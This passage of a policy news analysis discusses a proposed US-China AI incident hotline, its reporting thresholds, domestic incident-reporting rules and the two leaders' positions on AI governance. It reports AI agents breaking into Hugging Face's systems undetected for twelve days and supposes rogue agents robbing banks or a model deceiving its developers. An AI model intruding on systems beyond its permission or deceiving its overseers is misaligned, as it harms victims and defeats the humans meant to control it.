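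The AI talks have so far continued through a severe dispute over chips, which is encouraging after the balloon incident. But both governments have placed them under the trade negotiations, so a collapse of the truce in January might end the incident channel too. China did something similar in August 2022, when it cancelled military talks and suspended unrelated climate talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives.

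### What the channel still lacks

The channel has no public start date, no reporting threshold and no named office on either side. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the phone.

The threshold matters because analysts who support the channel would set it differently. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

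If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, the attack would have met Triolo's threshold on the first day but might never have met Chan's. A low threshold like Triolo's would give warning while an agent was still on a few machines, when it is easiest to halt. It would also lead to many more calls, each an admission that an American or Chinese company had lost control of something, and officials might stop treating them as urgent.

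Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Officials receiving the first reports might be unable to tell which had occurred. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion wasn't deliberate. An attacking country would also call it an accident. The most convincing reassurance would be to stop the machines the agent was using in view of the other side, but the published agreements don't require this.

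If Washington called to report that the rogue agent had reached Alibaba's servers at Zhangbei, the published terms would allow Beijing to do nothing, and Washington could do the same if Beijing reported an agent on Amazon's servers. The call would still be worth making, because Beijing would have its own reasons to stop an agent that was robbing Chinese banks and might not otherwise know where it was.

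A useful warning would have to include details that neither government likes to share. Officials receiving it would want to know how the agent got in, and telling them could reveal a software flaw that their government could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that its durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

### What each government needs at home first

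A government cannot warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. Triolo thinks both countries would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects each to need technical staff dedicated to the channel, perhaps in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator.

China is ahead on the first requirement, at least on paper, because its network operators must already report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But that rule might not cover a model that deceived its developers without breaking into any system. Local officials may also withhold bad news from Beijing, as they did in Wuhan early in the COVID-19 outbreak.

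No federal law requires American AI companies to report such incidents, and the bill in Congress would give them much longer to report than Chinese operators have. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could try out arrangements first. The state could collect reports from the many AI companies based there, but the federal government would still have to decide whether to tell the Chinese government.

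In July, OpenAI took twelve days to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a strict reporting law would not have helped much. If the victim had been Chinese, it could have waited as long for an explanation from Washington, even with a working hotline and a one-hour reporting rule. Better monitoring inside the companies would have saved more time than a hotline.

Bessent and He, who run the dialogue, lead trade talks and would not handle an incident. In China, the internet regulator sets the reporting rules, and the Department of Homeland Security would receive reports under the American bill. Senior negotiators can get a president's attention, which matters for a decision as large as halting a cloud region. For an urgent overnight call about an agent on rented servers, each country would do better to name an engineer who knows whom to contact at Amazon or Alibaba.

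Some analysts expect little more than talk for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may be about the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests the two sides begin by describing the risks they see and what each can do about them within its own system. This would at least show whether they mean the same thing by a loss of control, which they apparently did not in Geneva.

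### What the leaders have backed with action

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi took opposite positions on AI rules. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

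Their actions don't fit these positions well. The Trump administration forced Anthropic's two newest models offline in June. No comparable Chinese action is public, perhaps because Chinese models have given Beijing less cause for alarm, or because officials gave instructions privately, as they seem to do with the exam-period suspensions. Either way, other governments can judge only by the actions they see, and they have seen only Washington stop an advanced model.

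The June order, however, shows little sign of cooperation. Washington issued it alone, to keep the models from foreigners, and refused to exempt even Britain. Trump has otherwise relied on a voluntary accord with the companies and threatened to veto Democratic bills. His record suggests that he would act against a model he thought dangerous to the United States, but not that he would stop one at Beijing's request.

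Xi has backed his statements with reporting deadlines, emergency laws and official guidance on loss of control. These measures give Beijing the means to act within China and do little to weaken its position in the competition with Washington. He has not publicly offered anything that would constrain China, such as a list of large AI sites or access for foreign observers. Trump has made no comparable offer, and the November chip rule gave Beijing a new reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to slow China down.

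Despite Trump's dislike of global rules, he and Xi could agree to stop one dangerous system without creating a regulator or a treaty. Such an agreement would depend heavily on their personal relationship, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trump seems to consider the relationship sufficient. According to The Straits Times, he told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge.
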